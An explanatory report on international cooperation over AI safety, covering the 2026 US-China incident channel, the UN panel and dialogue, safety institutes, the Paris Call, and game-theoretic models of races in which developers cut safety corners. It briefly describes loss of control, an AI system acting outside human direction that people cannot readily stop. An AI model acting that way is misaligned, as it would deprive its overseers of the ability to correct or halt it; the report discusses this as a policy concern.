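# International cooperation on AI safety standards, the AI race, and security

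## What counts as cooperation on AI safety, and how much of it is there today?

International cooperation on AI safety is the attempt by governments and the companies that build advanced AI to agree across borders on how to test, secure, release or limit the technology. It became a separate diplomatic subject in November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of the most advanced systems. Governments have since added more summits, several declarations, an expert panel at the United Nations and, from September 2026, a dialogue between the United States and China, but very little of this is binding.

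The countries that would have to cooperate are also the ones competing hardest. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the UN's expert panel that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. An agreement without those two would leave out about nine tenths of that computing power. People who favor closer cooperation argue that neither country will accept burdens that the other avoids, so only common rules can make AI safe. Opponents answer that nobody could verify compliance with such rules, or that a government that followed them would lose the lead to one that did not.

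### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, was among them when it came out in 2026. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that by the middle of that year, worries about cybersecurity after the model's release were showing signs of changing the political calculation about dangerous AI. A model drops out of the category once better ones overtake it, which makes it hard to write a rule for "frontier" systems that will still make sense in two years.

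A safety standard is a stated requirement for how developers test, secure, release or limit AI. It can be a voluntary promise, a law or part of a treaty. For example, several companies promised in Paris in November 2026 to be able to shut down their own models, even during training. Under this definition, a weak or unenforced requirement is still a standard.

Race dynamics are the incentives that push each competitor to go faster because it fears that others will. In September 2026, President Donald Trump had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, on an alert system for AI incidents, but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on the news site ChinaTechNews. This is an example of race dynamics rather than an ordinary dislike of regulation because his reason concerned the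 US position relative to its rivals.

### Three meanings of "security"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "security", which people use for three different things.

Security can mean national security, which is a state's safety from other states and from armed groups. American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China are an example of this sense. It can also mean protecting technical secrets and a model's weights from spies and criminals. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can use them to run the model. A third meaning is safety from accidents, or unintended harm. The gravest kind is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it.

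Official names do not help distinguish safety from security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In Chinese, a single word, *anquan*, covers both, so the translator has to choose between "safety" and "security" when putting a Chinese statement into English.

The three aims can also conflict. Letting foreign inspectors examine a model might prevent an accident, but it would show them how the model works, so a politician who calls for "AI security" may want inspectors let in or kept out. The London think tank Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Chip controls raise a similar dispute, but here countries object to being denied technology. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology",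 which Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, interprets as a criticism of those controls.

### A five-step scale

Cooperation comes in degrees, and it helps to fix them before placing anything on the scale:

1. No contact. Rivals learn about each other's AI from spies, newspapers and published research.
2. Dialogue and incident channels. Officials meet to exchange views, and may have a line for warning each other when something goes wrong.
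3. Shared science and testing. Experts from several countries assess the same evidence, or test models by common methods and compare results.
4. Common standards. Governments hold their developers, or developers hold themselves, to the same stated requirements.
5. Binding limits with verification. The parties accept a legal ceiling on what anyone may build or do, and each has a means of checking that the others respect it.

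The scale measures how much the parties give up, not how much safer they become or how many countries take part. A working hotline could prevent a war, while a badly drafted treaty could fail to prevent anything. All the world's governments can meet and still be on the second step. Two countries can also be on several steps at once, for instance if their scientists work together while their diplomats refuse to meet.

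### The United States and China: a dialogue and a line for warnings

Official contact on AI between the United States and China was limited until recently. Their officials held one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration, and no regular series followed. The present arrangement grew out of trade diplomacy. Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussions as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. China's commerce ministry called these discussions the first dialogue on AI between the two countries. Roytburg reports that, according to Bessent, the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents related to national security.

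By the end of the visit Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue and to a channel for incidents. Each government then published its own account. The American one is a White House fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes at length. The Chinese one appeared through the state news agency, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They run almost in parallel:

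| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | risks and benefits related to SI | risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Channel | for SI incidents | for AI incidents |
| Terminology | both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | no such agreement on the list |

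In the American wording, "super intelligence" probably means AI in general, since the Trump administration applies the term to the whole technology. Trump likes it because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Most specialists use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, and under that definition no accident with today's models would qualify for the channel. The White House used the term when it announced the agreement, but the Chinese then left it out of their own text.

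Both versions share a larger gap. On the published terms, the two governments promised only to hold another exchange and set up a channel, so either could keep quiet about a serious accident without breaking a promise. The fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). It is also unclear what notice each side would give the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

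US officials have also been explicit about the limits of cooperation. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan. Trump posted before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is". But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, besides the AI channel, the two governments agreed at the summit to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries, an older and better understood kind of hotline.

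Expectations were higher for the next exchange, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, described a dialogue in which the two sides would share testing methods and an alert channel. He expected them to compare best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, which would have moved them from talking to the beginnings of shared testing.

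Trump and Xi met on 19 November, but the meeting is known to have added only modestly to cooperation on AI safety. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not for AI specifically. Xinhua's account doesn't mention testing. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a thin source, reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without going into a definition.

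Bessent added the most concrete detail a day later, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, this goes further than what Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024, which was human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting includes only a general statement by Xi about human control, so the evidence for the military commitment is Bessent's statement. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that an officer approves every strike or only that an officer switched the system on earlier that day.

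Meanwhile, the rivalry continued. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the big remaining disputes.

### The United Nations: everyone in the room

The UN process has two parts, a forum for governments and a panel of experts. The forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly promised in 2024 and later created by resolution. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, bringing together all 193 member states, companies, researchers and civil society groups. Tanner and colleagues report that it will meet again in New York in May 2027, when its current mandate ends. Governments that attend take on no obligations about how AI is built or tested. The United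 States took part at working level and stressed adoption and economic growth in its remarks.

Before the session, the organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank "capacity-building" first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and computers to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. For many states, then, cooperation on AI mainly means access to it. Chatham House similarly observes that many developing countries would rather secure infrastructure and data from the United States or China than write their own rules. A forum open to all states will reflect these priorities, and because the UN usually decides by consensus, it will be even harder for a minority that wants strict safety rules to get them.

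The expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, ranks higher on the scale because it does shared science. It has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year remit. Its co-chairs are the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel presented its first report at the Geneva session, and its next will inform the New York session. Bengio and Ressa chose not to recommend policies because they thought this would politicize the evidence. Their choice is understandable, given who funds and hosts the panel. But it means the panel gives findings without recommendations to a forum that has no power to act on them. The panel also warned in its report that clear evidence may arrive too late to be useful.

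### The institutes: testing by permission

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Several countries founded one around the time of the Bletchley summit. Chesterman recounts that Britain and the United States had both renamed theirs within two years. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Chesterman also notes that the 2025 summit replaced "safety" with "action" in its name, and that many attendees described it as closer to a trade show.

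The institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. It has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which again leaves out the word "safety". Members run joint testing exercises and compare methods, which makes the network the clearest case of shared testing between governments. Participation is voluntary, so no member has to test a given model, admit another member's experts or publish what it finds.

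A network of testers is limited by what its members can do in their own countries, where they mostly depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. The American center tests models before release under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, in place since 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in place since May 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. Chatham House finds that regulators generally lack the computing power to evaluate frontier models independently and rely on developers' own reports or voluntary access. Britain gave its institute, one of the best funded, £100 million over two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than the major private labs spend in a week.

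In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese state research body, launched its own initiative asking organizations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools and benchmarks. The world may therefore get two systems of shared testing with little contact between them. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described would connect them, if it takes place.

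### The Paris Call: a promise to write standards

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the closest thing yet to common standards. Heads of government and chief executives signed it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The first-day list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The declaration stayed open to new signatories, and a day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but listed nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

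The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although Bessent joined the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Their absence matters more than the signatures it received. The two governments with the most computing power have therefore not accepted the declaration, though two of the leading American developers have.

Signers' obligations vary with the verb used. Developers "commit" to two fairly definite things. They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and they will build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This shutdown commitment is broader than many safety promises, which cover only products on sale. Developers also commit to support evaluation by independent outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping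 with existing practices. They only "acknowledge" the risk that users can strip the safeguards out of models whose weights are public.

Governments commit to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, but only "recognize" a need for laws on who pays for large-scale damage. All signers agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. On incident reporting, the part closest to the US-China channel, they promise little, recognizing only the value of better arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

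The declaration's toughest-sounding commitment is to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but this covers only standards that competent national authorities have established or recognized. Where a country has none, there is nothing to comply with. The signers have also committed to establish a common framework for evaluation and risk management, but have set no date for it. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc adds that it contains no shared risk limits. The declaration is best classed as just short of common standards, because the signers have promised to write them and have accepted a few duties in the meantime.

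Both the Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency's version, include "verification" in a list of areas where the participants want immediate results, but the Canadian copy leaves the word out. This small discrepancy is a hint that verification is the difficult area, though it may be only a late edit.

### Limits that nobody has agreed to

Agreement on general principles is now very wide. At the White House in September, Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", and Roytburg notes that speakers at the UN Security Council, including Bengio and Pakistan's foreign minister, had used nearly the same words a day earlier. Bessent talks of keeping human judgment in command. These principles are easy to agree with because no government or developer has to change anything until somebody specifies what "control" requires and who decides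 whether a given model meets those requirements.

Even the written principles leave out many countries. According to the count Chesterman cites, a UN advisory body found in 2024 that only the seven wealthy countries of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred other countries had joined none.

More international groups have formed since, and not all of them are about safety. Twenty-nine countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed the agreement for China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. Pax Silica, an American-led group with 24 signatories, works on securing supplies of chips and minerals. Membership in either group shows more about where a country stands between Washington and Beijing than about how it wants developers to test their models.

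No international agreement sets binding limits on AI with verification. Chesterman describes the international response so far as "overwhelmingly non-binding" and says the main deficit is the absence of red lines, above all for AI that people could not control or contain. The one treaty with legal force, the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit how capable a model may be. The European Union's AI Act is also binding, but only for the EU market.

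Chatham House attributes the absence to the interests of the two main powers. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it sees no reason to constrain them by treaty. China will not open its developers' models to outside inspection. Chatham House wrote this before the September dialogue, and its claim that competition had brought global discussions to a standstill is now outdated. Its explanation has held up better, since nothing agreed in Washington or Shenzhen required either government to give up a capability or admit an inspector.

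Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the Security Council that countries deepen their cooperation in stages. They would begin with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems for verifying each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. Governments have instead started with alerts. A warning line is easy to set up, and it does not require either side to prove anything to the other.

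How much the missing limits matter depends on three questions. The first is whether countries and companies adopt safety standards even when cooperation is low, because their own voters, courts or customers demand them. The second is whether competition brings dangerous capabilities sooner. The third is whether a crisis short of catastrophe would be enough to produce lasting governance of AI. Chesterman holds that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and Chatham House thinks that lasting governance of AI may emerge only after one. If they are right, the third question matters most.

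## Why would competitors cut back on safety?

Competitors cut back on safety when being careful takes time and most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. A developer that spends an extra six months on testing may lose to a rival that skipped it. If the rival's technology then causes a disaster, others suffer along with the rival, so each competitor bears only part of the harm its own haste causes.

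During the race to build the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to wait for more calculations. The bomb team showed that this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues stayed worried until after the first test. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes the hurry partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

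In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) separates the effect of competing for a prize from the effect of sharing the risk. Gan models three AI labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%. Gan attributes about 65% of that difference in risk to competition for the prize, or 44% if racing is assumed to carry a 25% chance of catastrophe instead. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and fitted the model to them, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

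### A race that can be solved by hand

The best-known model of this problem is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

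In the model, every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the ratio of what a team would lose from a rival's success to what it would lose from a disaster, so a team that would lose ten times as much from a disaster has an enmity of 0.1, however much it dislikes the rival. Convincing a government that a disaster would be worse than it had thought therefore lowers its enmity in the model, just as improving its relations with the other side would.

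The higher the maximum capability, μ, the more skill matters relative to skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, which rarely changes who wins if μ is 10 but nearly always could if μ is 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the set of safety levels at which no team gains by changing only its own. Suppose n teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and all choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth se, so the team's expected gain is εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now riskier by ε, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), which is the equilibrium unless it exceeds 1, in which case the teams choose complete safety.

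Suppose there are two teams, with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5. Team A happens to have a capability of 1.2 and team B 0.9. What happens next depends on what they know:

- If neither knows any capability, both choose a safety level of 1.5/2 = 0.75. A wins by 0.45 to 0.15, and the chance of disaster is 25%.
- If each knows only its own, the equilibrium is s = c/(en − e + 1), which here is half of a team's capability. A chooses 0.6 and B chooses 0.45. A wins by 0.6 to 0.45, and the chance of disaster is 40%.
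- If both know both, B sees that it is only 0.3 behind. A loss would be as bad for B as a disaster, so it drops all precautions and scores 0.9. A can afford to spend only its lead, 0.3, on safety. It still wins, but the chance of disaster is 70%.

In the last case, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A different draw leads to the opposite conclusion. If A has 1.4 and B has 0.2, knowing both numbers lets A be completely safe and still win. If A knew only its own number, it would choose a safety level of 0.7 and run an unnecessary 30% risk.

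Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also give the average risk over all possible draws. The table shows the results for the race above and three variations on it.

| Race | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Enmity cut to 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams instead of two | 70% | 75% | 75% |
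| μ doubled to 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

The risk always falls when competitors feel less enmity or when skill matters more in the race, though Armstrong and colleagues think the technology itself mostly determines how much skill matters. They suggest steering research toward approaches where haste gains little, and reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

### More competitors, more haste

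Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each team then has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. But extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, for example, the risk of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

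In most later models, the number of competitors matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, where each firm divides its share between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms split the pool, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In the model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. A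 limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a small industry.

Gan also finds that labs race harder when there are more of them, provided that the industry's total hazard at a given research effort stays the same. If each new lab adds its own hazard, every lab may slow down a little, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

### When does knowing more make a race more dangerous?

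In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger is lowest when no team knows anything about anyone's capability. This is the paper's most surprising result, and it is awkward for advocates of cooperation. Rivals would learn more about each other from shared testing and published evaluations, which the signers of the Paris Call promised and Bessent proposed to China.

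But most of the added risk in the two-team race comes from teams learning their own capability, which raises the risk from 25% to 50%. Learning the rival's capability as well adds only two percentage points. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could argue that AI teams were effectively ignorant of their own capability, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. That argument is harder to defend now that developers routinely compare their models with their rivals'. International openness mainly affects the second step, in which teams that already know their own capability learn everyone else's.

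Letting teams know each other's skill as well as their own can make the race safer or more dangerous. When teams know only their own skill, a dangerous outcome requires a weak winner, which means that every team must be weak. When they know everyone's, it requires only that the top two teams be close in skill. As skill comes to matter more, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close, so sharing the information becomes riskier than keeping it private. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, this happens when μ, the importance of skill, reaches about 1.67. Below that, disclosure makes the race safer.

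All this assumes that the highest score is certain to win. Under that assumption, two well-matched rivals that can see each other will give up nearly any amount of safety for a slight lead. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues make victory probabilistic and keep the rest of the model, with two states in place of teams. If one state's score exceeds the other's by d, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race and e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 57% of the time if m is 1, 86% if m is 6, and almost always if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

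Disclosure can lead states to compete less if they learn they are far apart in capability, but to cut corners on safety if they learn they are close. In a decisive race, the harm from cutting corners can outweigh the benefit of reduced competition. As luck matters more, close rivals gain less by cutting corners, so both become more careful. States that keep their capabilities secret respond more slowly to this change, so disclosure becomes the safer policy. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, this happens at an m of 6.

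Nobody has measured m for AI, so that threshold has no direct practical use. The effect of disclosure can also be small. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues describe the limit of extreme decisiveness, and even there, for the same enmity and μ, they give a risk of about 49% with or without disclosure. Disclosure would add more risk where skill matters more, as in the last row of the table.

### Four races, and how much they prove

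Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four historical cases:

- **Large gap, kept secret: intercontinental missiles.** In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted of a missile arsenal that they did not have. The US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.
- **Large gap, publicly known: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.** Most states without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are and have chosen not to race.
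- **Small gap, publicly known: the space race.** The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that the Soviet program was ahead of theirs. They revived a delayed program and launched a satellite four months later.
- **Small gap, kept secret: South Africa's nuclear weapons.** The country built six in secret without setting off a race with its rivals.

These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and each has other explanations. States that joined the treaty also received civilian nuclear technology and feared retaliation if they raced. The missile case is the most instructive for AI because the boasts came without proof. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented that buildup, which is a reason to check claims about capability as well as exchange them.

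Competitors' beliefs about how decisive a race is may matter as much as how decisive it actually is. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take and had begun to conceal results. Spending on the bomb rose to 0.4% of US economic output by 1944. Similarly, a developer that expects more computing power to yield a better model on schedule will treat the AI race as decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can raise the risk.

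In both models so far, only the winner's precautions affect the risk. That assumption is hard to defend for AI, where several developers release powerful systems and any of them could have an accident. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, the risk rises whatever the states know. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, and the weaker state, which tends to take fewer of them, contributes more of the risk.

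Knowing how far behind it is may not calm a desperate laggard either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a laggard holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. When hostility is intense, a wider gap can raise the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of work by Stafford and others. Disclosing a large American lead might therefore reassure China or alarm it, depending on what China thinks the United States would do with the lead.

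### Sharing discoveries, and watching over time

Sharing discoveries is different from revealing how far ahead a lab is. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish every capability finding slow down to the pace of the common rule. No lab can get ahead, so they stop racing, and each lab's research advances every lab's capabilities, so each bears the full risk that it adds. *Racing to the Precipice* seems to imply the opposite, since two teams that know they are equally capable take no precautions at all, but those teams can still win by cutting corners. Sharing helps only if it removes the advantage of going faster. Gan concedes that real releases fall short of this because they come late, omit some research and also reach foreign rivals.

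Armstrong's model also leaves out time, because its teams choose once and cannot react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop. If each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, competition cannot push the technology beyond a definite point. If detection is too slow, both may race forever, because neither can count on the other to respond in time. Fudenberg and Koh still call transparency "double-edged" because, when trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Only much faster detection removes this problem.

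In their later model, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay between building a model internally and deploying it usually makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain, because a firm can use the delay to build a lead before its rival notices. The delay makes no difference when the risk is so low that no slowdown holds, or so high that one holds anyway. *Racing to the Precipice* warns that knowing more about rivals' progress can increase the danger, but this result points the other way for rivals that can respond to each other's moves. Whether they keep to a slowdown also depends on factors other than information.

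The pessimistic results could also reverse if competitors consider a disaster bad enough. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which a disaster can do more harm than winning is worth, and find conditions under which pausing is in each state's own interest.

### When would regulation help?

A regulator should not necessarily stop competitors from cutting corners. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whichever behavior earns the most. Pairs of developers race through many rounds toward a large prize. A careful developer pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. A careless one avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, s, but with probability p a setback wipes out everything it has earned.

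Two developers share the prize whether both are careful or both are careless, but a careless pair reaches it s times as fast and keeps it with probability 1 − p. If the prize is close and much larger than any earnings along the way, the careful pair therefore does better when p is greater than 1 − 1/s.

Careful behavior spreads by imitation only if the risk is higher than that. A careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful opponent and half against a careless one, for a total of one and a half prizes. A careful developer wins half the prize against a careful opponent and nothing against a careless one. After accounting for speed (s) and risk (p), careful developers do better only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

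If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%:

| Chance of a setback | What developers do | What regulation does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cut corners, and on average gain by it | Slows useful work |
| 33% to 78% | Cut corners, though all would gain from care | Helps |
| Above 78% | Take care without being told | Is not needed |

With two developers, caution spreads by itself only above the top threshold, which is nearly a four-in-five chance of ruin. The threshold rises as more developers join the race, until no level of risk is high enough to make them careful voluntarily, because a single careless developer can win.

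If the prize is far off, earnings along the way matter more, and the advice can reverse. If a regulator catches careless work 60% of the time, then with the costs and earnings that Han and colleagues use, developers will be careful even when the chance of a setback is below about 22%, where all of them would earn more by moving fast. Han and colleagues say that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases. A government therefore needs to know roughly how close the prize is before it can tell whether to discourage or encourage risk-taking.

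The case against regulation at low risk depends on Han and colleagues measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff. They also tried spreading the setback among everyone in the race, and the thresholds for a close prize did not change. But the average still excludes people outside the race. If a disaster could kill bystanders, carelessness stops being worthwhile at a much lower risk than 33%, and the range of risks at which rules only slow useful work shrinks or disappears. The model suits a faulty commercial product better than a loss of control. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that detected carelessness might lengthen the race, for example by damaging public trust in AI.

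Another assumption is that all developers are equally connected. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed developers in networks where a few compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Cutting corners became much rarer, but did not disappear, in the zone where regulation would help. When a small number of the best-connected developers were committed to safety, many of the rest followed. This might favor an agreement among a few leading companies over a treaty with everyone. However, the effect almost vanished when the researchers divided each developer's payoff by its number of competitors, so it depends on well-connected developers earning more. Their networks also had a hundred or more members, while the frontier has a handful of companies and two dominant states. Neither state is likely to copy the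 other just because the other is well connected.

People who play the game do not follow the theory closely. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Domingos and Han with a two-player version in which only the winner could suffer the setback. Theory predicted that players would start aggressively if the maximum risk was 60% and carefully if it was 90%, but the experiment found no clear difference between the two risk levels. In exploratory analyses, players' later choices to cut corners were linked to the opponent's previous move, whether they were ahead or behind, and how they had started.

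## Can rivals hold back when nobody can force them to?

No authority can make the United States and China slow down their work on AI, and a company that slows down cannot make its rivals follow. Restraint lasts only if each side prefers it, given what it expects the other to do. Game theorists have found several sets of conditions under which that happens, but both the conditions and the advice that follows from them differ a good deal from model to model.

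### Two dilemmas and their remedies

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to a race. But the petition fits a trust dilemma equally well, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will.

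*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that a small change in the stakes can turn one into the other. In its model, two countries choose once between a careful pace and an accelerated one. The country that reaches AGI first receives A and the other receives B. A careful country that faces an accelerating one still wins with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm that a rushed AI might do.

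Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. With a shared cost of 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma (Country 1's payoff comes first in each cell):

| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Country 1 gets 7 rather than 6 by accelerating against a careful rival, and 5 rather than 3 by accelerating against a rival that does the same. Country 2 faces the same choice, so both accelerate and end up with 5. With a shared cost of 3, the same race is a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt:

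| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A country that accelerates against a careful rival now gets 5 instead of 6, so joint care is an equilibrium. Joint acceleration is also an equilibrium, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 3 by accelerating too and only 1 by staying careful. In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. The left side, which is 2 here, is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before it pays the shared cost.

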